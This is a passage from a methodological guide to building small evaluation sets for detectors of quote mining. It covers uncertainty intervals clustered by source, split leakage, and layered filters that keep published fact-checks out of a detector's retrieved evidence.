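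Miller found a similar spread on reading tests, where several questions share a passage. Standard errors that accounted for this grouping were 3.05 times the ordinary ones on one test and 1.10 times on another. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), other recent work found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small.

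#### Resampling by source

A builder can get an interval that respects the grouping by resampling whole sources:

1. List the sources, for example 20 of them with 60 cases.
2. Draw 20 sources at random, allowing repeats, and include all the cases from each.
3. Calculate recall on the drawn cases.
4. Repeat thousands of times and take the middle 95 percent of the results.

To compare two detectors, the builder calculates the difference in their recall in each draw. This replaces the McNemar test, which would treat three excerpts from one speech as independent. A simpler alternative is to pick one excerpt per source at random before testing.

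The method needs enough sources. In Qiu's maths experiments, its 95 percent intervals covered the true score 97 percent of the time with 50 templates, 93 percent with 20 and 85 percent with 10. With two code repositories, coverage fell to 53 percent. When sources were few, it worked better to multiply the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, using an r estimated from other data. For the 60 cases above, that would make the interval about 1.4 times as wide.

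#### Keeping each source in one split

Developers often adjust a detector's prompt or threshold on one part of a dataset and test it on the rest. All cases from one source belong in the same part, including a distorting excerpt and its copy with an honest caption. Otherwise, a transcript used for tuning could reappear in the test.

Such overlap is easy to miss. Qiu first split the maths templates into pilot and held-out data within each difficulty level, so no template appeared in both. But the levels shared their original questions, and 28 to 37 of the roughly 35 questions in the pilot data also appeared in the held-out data. Splitting by original question left the main result unchanged but made a second result look worse. Splitting quotations by fact-check article would risk the same overlap, since articles from two outlets may lead to the same speech.

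### Ways to enlarge the set

A builder who needs more than 60 cases can look in other languages. Adding Spanish and Hindi would raise 60 English cases to about 86, based on each language's share of the VeriTaS claims and assuming that quote mining is equally common and equally easy to trace in all three.

The work mainly takes people's time. Rothermel and colleagues had at least two native or near-native speakers check each claim in their evaluation, and a quote-mining labeller has to follow a whole speech. Translated fact-checks also bring more duplicates, because AFP and others publish the same article in different languages. No one has rigorously checked VeriTaS for duplicates across languages.

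The mix of languages in a test set could also widen or narrow the gap between two detectors. On the VeriTaS claims from early 2026, GPT-5.2 with a search tool had a squared error of 0.261 in English and 0.393 in other languages. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 0.172 and 0.188.

Older cases are easier to add, since they need no new labellers. But their links are more likely to be dead, their ratings may follow earlier definitions, and they may be in models' training data. Overlap with training data can make a larger set more misleading than a small one. Suppose a detector's recall is 0.70 on new clips and 0.85 on old ones, because some of the old ones were in its training data. A set with 60 new and 120 old cases would give a recall of about 0.80, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.85. This narrow interval excludes the detector's real recall on new clips. A builder who uses older cases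 should report results on them separately.

Looser inclusion rules could admit spliced quotations, paraphrased headlines or cases with doubtful labels. Doubling the set from 60 to 120 cases would narrow the margin of error from about 10 points to 7. But if the looser rules also raised the share of wrong labels from 5 to 20 percent, the measured recall of a detector whose true recall is 0.90 would fall by 12 points. Spliced quotations and paraphrased headlines with clear labels do less harm, but if they were included, the score would no longer measure only quote mining.

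Artificial distortions are the easiest cases to add, and their labels are certain, but they are less realistic. Altuncu and colleagues warn that synthetic claims may lack the natural language and rich context of real misinformation, and cannot keep up with how it changes. Artificial cases can still help identify which kinds of omission a detector misses. Their results should be averaged separately from those for real cases, because a thousand artificial excerpts would outweigh 60 real ones.

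If a builder has the money, adding more languages is usually the best way to spend it, because this adds new speeches as well as new excerpts. If the builder can't afford that, a small, clean set with confidence intervals that reflect its uncertainty is better than a large, mixed one.

### Subgroups too small to report

Recall estimates are less certain for subgroups of a small test set. If 12 of the 60 excerpts are in Spanish and the detector flags 9 of them, its Spanish recall is 0.75, with an interval from 0.47 to 0.91. If it flags 39 of the 48 English excerpts, its English recall is 0.81. These results don't show that the detector is weaker in Spanish, because the Spanish estimate is too uncertain.

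A reasonable rule is to give no percentage for a subgroup with fewer than about 30 independent sources. Even at 30, the confidence interval is nearly 30 points wide. In a set of 60, this rule excludes separate percentages for individual fact-checkers, speakers and most languages. The builder can still publish the counts for these subgroups, such as "9 of 12", without comparing them.

Scores by political party need particular care because they would attract attention. If a detector catches 7 of 8 distorted quotes from one party's politicians and 5 of 8 from the other's, the difference of two cases could easily be chance. If political balance matters, the builder should choose that comparison in advance and collect enough cases for it.

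NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* opened draft guidance to comment until 31 March 2026. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the draft similarly recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against applying results beyond a benchmark's intended scope. Builders who publish each detector's answer to every case, with a label for its source, also let others combine several small sets later and examine subgroups too small to study in any one set.

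## Keeping fact-check articles out of retrieval

Leakage occurs when a published verdict reaches the detector. Test sets built from fact-checkers' archives are especially prone to it because every distorting excerpt in them has at least one published verdict.

Software that finds existing fact-checks is useful, but *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) treats this as a different task from judging a claim that nobody has checked yet. A clip that appeared this morning has no fact-check, so a score achieved by copying verdicts is little evidence of how a detector would handle it.

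### How a verdict reaches a detector

| Route | Example | Why a builder may overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| The fact-check behind the test case | FactCheck.org's article on the Zelenskyy clip | The builder knows this address, so it is the easiest to block |
| Other outlets' checks | StopFake, Mimikama and CNN on the same clip | Some are in other languages or on general news sites |
| Copies | An AFP article republished in another language, or a page saved in a web archive | The address differs from the original |
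| News reports of the check | A political story that mentions that fact-checkers rejected Greene's claim | It appears in an ordinary news outlet |
| Search results | The title "Zelenskyy Did NOT Say US Should Send Its Sons, Daughters To War" | The detector reads it without opening the page |
| Platform labels | A "missing context" notice on the misleading post | The detector may have a good reason to open the post |
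| Training data | Any of these pages, if a model learned from them | No search filter can remove it |

The finished test set is a further route if the builder publishes the labels on an open web page.

Glockner and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict PolitiFact's ratings from search results without showing it the claims. On claims whose results included detectable leaks, the model reached an F1 of 0.55 from the titles and 0.37 from the text beneath them. On the other claims, neither score was above 0.25. A tool that stops a detector from opening PolitiFact's pages but still lists their titles would therefore leave much of the leak in place.

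A fact-check's title can give the answer away even if it doesn't state a verdict. In *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2024) cite a Snopes headline that only asks whether a NASA photo shows a "portal" on Mars. They consider such a title harmless unless the system also reads the article. In a quote-mining set, however, the title alone may give the answer away, because all the distorting excerpts have fact-checks and most of the faithful ones do not. A detector could simply flag any excerpt that has a fact-check. The filter should therefore delete the whole search result, not just the verdict.

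### How much leakage studies have found

Glockner and colleagues examined MultiFC, a dataset of claims from 26 fact-checking organisations. Its creators had searched Google for each claim and stored the results as evidence. Among 16,244 claims that fact-checkers had rated false or misleading, 8,999 had at least one result whose address matched a list of 19 fact-checking sites or sections. Another 2,268 had no such address but had a result containing a telltale phrase, such as "hoax" or "fact check". For one of these claims, a Pinterest page repeated that reports about the country singer Merle Haggard's will were fake. Together the two tests found leaks for 11,267 claims, or 69 percent.

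The researchers then checked the filter by hand. In a sample of 100 claims with flagged results, 83.9 percent of the 230 flagged results were leaks, and 97 of the claims had at least one. In another sample of 100 claims where the filter had found nothing, 32 had leaks. Applying those rates to the whole collection suggests that about 77 percent of the claims had leaked evidence, and that the filter identified roughly seven in eight of those claims.

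Most of the wrongly flagged results were of two kinds. Some concerned a different claim about the same incident or subject. For example, a page on Barack Obama's supposed promise to keep unemployment under 8 percent was flagged for a claim that he had promised 5.7 or 6 percent. Others discussed "fake news" or fact-checking in general, without reporting a verdict.

Leaked results also raised the scores. The researchers tested the same trained model on 2,103 PolitiFact claims that had both leaked and unleaked results, using each kind separately. It chose the right rating out of six for 57.6 percent of the claims with leaked results and 25.8 percent with unleaked ones. Because both tests used the same claims, differences in claim difficulty can't explain the gap. However, the model's training data contained many leaks, and a model trained without them might have done better on the unleaked results.

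The effect was smaller for 481 claims from Snopes, where accuracy was 71.9 percent with leaked results and 60.5 percent without them. Snopes had rated 73 percent of those claims false, so a program that always answered "false" would have been more accurate than the model in either case. The leaked results mainly made the model more likely to answer "false".

Chrysidis and colleagues warn that removing the fact-check article a claim came from does not stop leakage, because other outlets check the same claim and other sites repeat the findings. To detect such pages, they trained a classifier on CREDULE, a collection they built of 91,632 articles sorted into credible, unreliable and fact-checked. They then ran the classifier on 1,611 titles of web pages that other researchers had gathered as evidence for VERITE, a benchmark of miscaptioned images. It labelled 35.3 percent of the titles as fact-checks.

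That figure is an estimate from a classifier that sorted only 79.5 percent of titles correctly in testing. It also labelled 14.1 percent of the titles gathered for NewsCLIPpings as fact-checks. Many of those labels could be errors, because a program made the mismatches in that set and fact-checkers had no reason to examine them. In VERITE, the classifier labelled 45.2 percent of the titles gathered for true and miscaptioned images as fact-checks, but only 14.5 percent of those for images that researchers had paired with a claim themselves. The 45.2 percent is good evidence of leakage, though the 14.5 percent may be mostly classifier error.

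None of these studies measured leakage for quotations separately. Viral clips attract many fact-checks, so the rate for quote mining could well be higher.

### Two ways quote mining differs

Removing fact-checks leaves little evidence against most misinformation. Glockner and colleagues examined 100 claims for which their filter had found no leaks, and only 15 had any refuting evidence that did not depend on a fact-check. They argue that this is normal, because false claims spread when reliable information is scarce. Before someone claimed that vaccine production would kill half a million sharks, for example, nobody had written that it would not.

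In quote mining, the refutation exists before the misleading excerpt does. Zelenskyy gave his full answer at a press conference on 24 February 2023, and the clip was cut from it later. A rule that admits only pages older than the clip should therefore remove the fact-checks and keep the press conference.

The rule fails when the copy of a source was published later than the source itself. An official transcript may appear a week after a speech, and a broadcaster may upload the full recording only after a clip from it has caused controversy. John Adams's letter of 1817 is an extreme case. Every web page that reproduces it dates from the last few decades, and people may have been misquoting it in print long before then, so a strict date limit could exclude every online copy.

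Builders can avoid this by exempting the identified full source from the date limit and dating it by the event instead of the upload. The exemption should cover only the speech or document itself, because a recording uploaded after the controversy may have a title such as "What he really said" or comments that explain how the quote was misleading. Builders should remove the title and comments and keep the words of the source.

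The fact-check may also be the easiest place to find the missing context. A detector that reads FactCheck.org's article on Zelenskyy gets both the verdict and the one passage it needs from two hours of talk. Removing the article makes the test fairer and much harder. If recall falls after filtering, the detector may have been copying verdicts, or it may judge context well but have trouble finding it.

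The full source also helps only if the detector knows that the excerpt came from it. Another speech in which Zelenskyy discussed NATO would not show that the clip was misleading. For 49 of the 75 false claims that Glockner and colleagues analysed, fact-checkers had to establish what the claimant had relied on. Quotations are easier to trace than most claims because a search for their exact words can lead to the right event.

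### A layered filter

No single rule blocks every way a fact-check article can enter the retrieval results, so a builder needs several in sequence. The rules that take the least work to apply come first, because they reduce the number of pages a model or a person has to read. The filter should process search results, including titles and any summary the search engine generates, before they reach the detector.

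#### Domain list

*A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (V, Prabhu and Anand, 2025) excluded more than 150 fact-checking domains when gathering web evidence for about 15,000 numerical claims. *DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2025), a fact-checking system that searches the web, excluded only major fact-checking websites and sites that forbid automated access. Even 150 domains is far fewer than the 848 publishers that Rothermel and colleagues identified in ClaimReview records. A test-set builder can extend the list with the domains in the address field of those records.

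A domain list misses reposts, new outlets and fact-checks on general news sites. Blocking all of CNN would remove Dale's article on the Zelenskyy clip, but also CNN's reporting of the press conference. Where a news site's fact-checking section has its own address, it is better to block only that section, as Glockner and colleagues did for *The Washington Post*. They also searched for each pattern anywhere in an address, which catches many archived copies because a web archive's address often includes the original one.

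The list wrongly removes source material that fact-checkers host themselves, such as a transcript they made. The builder can replace this material with their saved copy of the full source.

#### Date limit

V and colleagues added a "before:" date to each search query so that the search engine returned only pages published before the claim. Braun and colleagues also restricted searches to sources older than the claim when they knew the claim's date.

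The choice of cutoff date is critical for clips that circulate more than once. Full Fact checked the Zelenskyy clip in March 2025, two years after most other outlets. A cutoff based on the date of Full Fact's article would let through every fact-check from 2023. The cutoff should be the date of the earliest documented misleading use.

Pages that change after publication also get past the date limit. An encyclopedia article on Mitt Romney's campaign may predate his remark about firing people but now include a paragraph explaining it. An archived snapshot from before the limit solves this, if one exists. Chrysidis and colleagues also note that the dates Google supplies are not consistently accurate.

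Date limits wrongly remove late copies of the full source and good background material that happens to be recent. They can also leave a test set with fewer usable cases. Undated pages need their own rule. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) built *RAEGNet* to detect fake news from text and images, and did not count undated pages as evidence older than the news item. Restricting the system to older evidence lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 84.3 to 83.7 percent on SSS, their set of 7,997 news items. But it scored 81.6 percent with no evidence, so it depended far less on retrieval than a quote-mining detector should.

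#### Phrase match

This layer searches the remaining titles and text for wording typical of fact-checks. Glockner and colleagues used patterns such as "falsely", "rumor", "myth", "unfounded" and the names of PolitiFact and Snopes. For quote mining, a builder should add the phrases that helped find the cases, such as "out of context", "did not say" and "full video".

A phrase match misses pages that explain the context in ordinary words. For example, "Romney was talking about health insurers" reveals the answer but contains none of the patterns. Phrase matching also misses pages in other languages unless someone translates the list.

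The filter's wrong removals are more dangerous here than in other kinds of fact-checking, because it can remove the full source. Politicians complain about "fake news" and accuse opponents of spreading myths, and the verdict terms that Shen and colleagues filter include "true" and "false". A two-hour transcript will usually contain at least one of those two words. The builder should exempt the full source by its address, and remove other pages only when the patterns occur near the speaker's name or words from the excerpt.

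#### Near-duplicate match

The builder already has the text of every fact-check found for the case, so a program can look for pages that copy from them. A simple measure is the share of the fact-check's five-word sequences that also occur in the retrieved page:

overlap = |F ∩ P| / |F|

Here F is the set of five-word sequences in the fact-check and P is the set in the page. A high value means the page reproduces much of the fact-check, even if it adds other material.

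Fact-checks of quotations quote the full source at length, so this measure can flag the source itself. If an 800-word fact-check includes 300 words of the speaker's answer, the complete transcript would have an overlap of about 0.37, enough for a strict filter to remove it. If the builder first deletes the quoted speech from F, the transcript's overlap falls to nearly 0. A blog that copied 400 of the fact-checker's own 500 words would still score about 0.8.

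This match misses translations, loose summaries and copies of fact-checks that the builder never found. It also wrongly removes pages that share standard text, such as an outlet's notice about its methods, unless the builder also deletes that text.

#### Model screening

A language model can recognise when a page explains the trick without using telltale words. Shen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, each news claim with a page that had passed their earlier filters, and asked whether the page directly revealed the claim's label. They told the model to count an official denial or clarification as leakage if it amounted to a complete verdict. They allowed independent facts, timelines and source statements, even when published later.

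They report how much evidence remained at each stage. These are the counts for SSS.

| Evidence | Retrieved | After explicit filtering | After model screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older than the news item | 18,526 | 12,324 | 8,606 |
| Later than the news item | 21,718 | 9,167 | 6,551 |

The model removed 30 percent of the older pages that reached it and 29 percent of the later ones. A page published before a news item can rarely contain a verdict on it, so many of the removals of older pages were probably mistakes, though resurfaced rumours and wrong dates may explain some. The pattern was more plausible on Fakeddit, another dataset, where the model removed 20 percent of the older pages and 37 percent of the later ones.

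Shen and colleagues report that people who inspected retained evidence found no direct disclosure of a label or verdict. Nobody inspected the removed pages, so the rate of wrong removals is unknown.

For quote mining, the prompt should distinguish pages that comment on the excerpt or on somebody's use of it from pages that only report or reproduce the original remarks, which should stay. Without that distinction, a model may well filter out the full source because, in a sense, it does reveal the answer.

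Chrysidis and colleagues trained a classifier that is an alternative needing fewer resources. On another dataset, it recognised 95.0 percent of documents from fact-checking websites but labelled 6.4 percent of documents from credible news outlets as fact-checks. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 retrieved pages were fact-checks, the classifier would miss 5 of them and wrongly remove about 58 other pages. It was trained on articles published between 2016 and 2022, so its performance on newer outlets is uncertain.

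#### Manual audit

Somebody has to read samples of both the retained and the removed pages. Reading only the retained ones reveals leaks but not lost evidence.

Checking only a sample of the retained pages can miss leaks that affect many cases. If a reader finds no leaks in 100 pages, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of leaking pages still extends to 3.7 percent. At that rate, with ten pages per case and leaks scattered at random, nearly a third of the cases would have at least one leaking page. Sampling is rarely justified for small sets. A set of 60 distorting excerpts with ten pages each has only 600 pages, so the builder can read them all.

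People miss leaks in languages they cannot read and in long pages they skim. They may also remove useful reporting because they know the answer and see hints of it where there are none. A written rule helps. Glockner and colleagues counted any mention of the claim's verification as a leak, even if it sounded neutral, because nobody can tell what a model might learn from it.

The table shows how the layers would treat several pages about the Zelenskyy clip. The blog, the reader's reply and the news report are invented examples.

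| Page | Outcome |
|---|---|
| FactCheck.org's article | The domain list removes it |
| CNN's fact-check | The date limit removes it, if CNN's site is not on the list |
| A blog that copies Full Fact's article under a false date | The near-duplicate match removes it |
| A reader's reply on the day of the clip: "He meant if Russia attacks NATO" | Model screening removes it |
| A news report of 24 February that quotes the whole answer | It stays |
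| *The Telegraph*'s full recording | It stays, with an exemption from the phrase match |

The news report is legitimate evidence, even if it makes the case easy, because a detector could have found it on the day the clip appeared.

### Open search or a fixed collection

With open search, the detector queries the live web through the filter. With a fixed collection, it can search only the documents the builder saved for that case.

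Open search is closer to real use and tests whether a detector can find the source among everything else online. But search results change and new fact-checks keep appearing, so two detectors tested a month apart may retrieve different pages. Some models also have built-in search tools that a builder cannot fully filter.

A fixed collection gives every detector the same evidence, and people can audit it once. The main danger is that it may lack relevant evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) examined the archived web collections that accompany AVeriTeC. Of 99 claims whose annotators had cited web pages, only 39 had every cited page in their collection, and 33 had none. Braun and colleagues, who used the collections for AVeriTeC's development claims, describe them as containing the necessary evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues drew their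 claims from the training data, so the two groups may have seen collections of different quality.

Collection size also affects accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter model on the same claims from three datasets, first with small stores of annotated evidence and then with full collections. With a single search, accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower on the full collections. For the AVeriTeC claims, part of the drop could be due to reduced leakage. The small stores held answers written by annotators, who sometimes stated the fact-checker's conclusion in their own words, while the full collections held ordinary web pages.

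Someone building a quote-mining test set can avoid the worst of these problems by putting the saved full source into every collection. The other documents should be plausible distractors, such as the speaker's other speeches on the subject and news reports from before the date limit.

The search queries used to gather the distractors can leak the missing context. V and colleagues had a language model write queries from each fact-check to imitate a fact-checker's search. Because a detector could not do this for a new claim, they also trained a smaller model to write queries from the claim alone. A query such as "Zelenskyy Baltic states NATO aid" already contains the missing condition, and gathering documents with such queries will fill the collection with pages about the decisive point. Builders should write the queries from the excerpt and its caption only.

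The number of documents per case should not reveal the label. Shen and colleagues found substantially more evidence for real news than for fake news in their data. In a quote-mining set, the filter removes more pages for distorting excerpts, because those are the ones with fact-checks, so a detector could learn that fewer documents means a distorting excerpt. Adding distractors until every case has the same number of documents removes this clue.

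For most small sets, a fixed collection is a better basis for the main score than filtered open search. Builders can still report a score from the filtered search separately, with the date of the test and a saved copy of the results.

### What models remember

A filter controls what a detector can look up, but a language model may have learned the verdict in training. In tests on VeriTaS, Rothermel and colleagues found that models without search made more errors on claims from after their knowledge cutoffs, the dates when their training data ends. This suggests that training data helped the models with older claims, but it doesn't show whether the models had learned the verdicts themselves or only general knowledge of the period.

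Braun and colleagues looked for the same effect with GPT-4o, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. They collected 300 English claims from fact-checks published between November 2023 and January 2025. Without search, GPT-4o labeled 62.1 percent of AVeriTeC claims correctly but only 35.2 percent of the newer ones. DEFAME, which used the same model with search tools, scored 70.5 percent on AVeriTeC and 69.7 percent on the newer claims.

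The 27-point drop overstates the effect of memory, because the two sets have different mixes of labels. Always answering "refuted" would score 61 percent on the AVeriTeC claims and 43 percent on the newer ones, so GPT-4o scored about 1 point above that strategy on the older set and 8 points below it on the newer one. Some of its errors on the newer claims were also answers that it lacked evidence, which is reasonable for a model that cannot search.

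A recent fact-check can cover an old case. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that some of their claims may concern older events that fact-checkers had revisited. Full Fact's 2025 article on the Zelenskyy clip would have passed a test based on publication date, although at least nine other outlets had covered the clip in 2023. A case counts as later than the cutoff only if both its source event and its first misleading use came after that date, which excludes most famous quotations.

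A model may also remember the full source without remembering any verdict. It has probably seen Adams's letter many times and could supply the next sentence from memory. This is real knowledge of the context, but the model would not have it for yesterday's press conference. A builder can test for this memory by turning off search, giving the model the excerpt, and asking what came immediately before and after it.

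Editing the source is a stronger test. In a fixed collection, the builder can make a second version of Zelenskyy's answer in which he says unconditionally that Americans will have to fight in Ukraine. The excerpt is faithful to that version, so a detector that reads the document should stop flagging the excerpt, while one that relies on memory will probably still flag it. The builder should keep altered documents out of the main score and clearly label any that are published, since they contain invented quotations from real people.

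### Measuring the leak that remains

A no-search baseline is the easiest check to run. V and colleagues trained a model to predict verdicts from the claims alone and compared it with the same kind of model given different evidence.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (always the commonest verdict) | 57.0% |
| Claim only | 63.2% |
| Claim and filtered web evidence | 65.3% |
| Claim and the fact-checker's own explanation | 69.7% |

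Most of the gain over always guessing the most common verdict came from the wording of the claims. The filtered evidence added only 2 points, so an overall accuracy of 65 percent would have been a poor measure of the model's use of evidence.

Comparing a detector's scores with and without the filter shows how much the remaining routes help it. Both runs should use the same cases and the same version of the detector. Because filtering also makes the context harder to find, the builder should add a run that gives the detector only the decisive passage. The recall figures below are invented to show how to read the results.

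| Condition | Recall |
|---|---|
| No search and no source | 0.30 |
| Filtered collection | 0.65 |
| Filtered collection, decisive passage supplied | 0.80 |
| Unfiltered search | 0.92 |

In this example, finding the passage accounts for 15 points of the 27-point gap between filtered and unfiltered search, and published verdicts probably account for the other 12. The split is rough because a fact-check also explains how to interpret the passage. The builder should also report false-alarm rates for the same runs. Leaks mostly raise recall, because few faithful excerpts have a fact-check.

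Small differences between runs may be due to chance. Pavlíček and colleagues ran 293 claims through one model twice, with identical requests and settings meant to make its answers repeatable, and 20 of the verdicts changed. At that rate, about 4 verdicts in a set of 60 would differ between two runs with the same filter, so each condition needs several runs.

Cases that a detector gets right only when the filter is off are worth examining one by one. If the detector's log records the pages it opened, the builder can see whether it relied on a fact-check or on a legitimate report that the filter should have kept.
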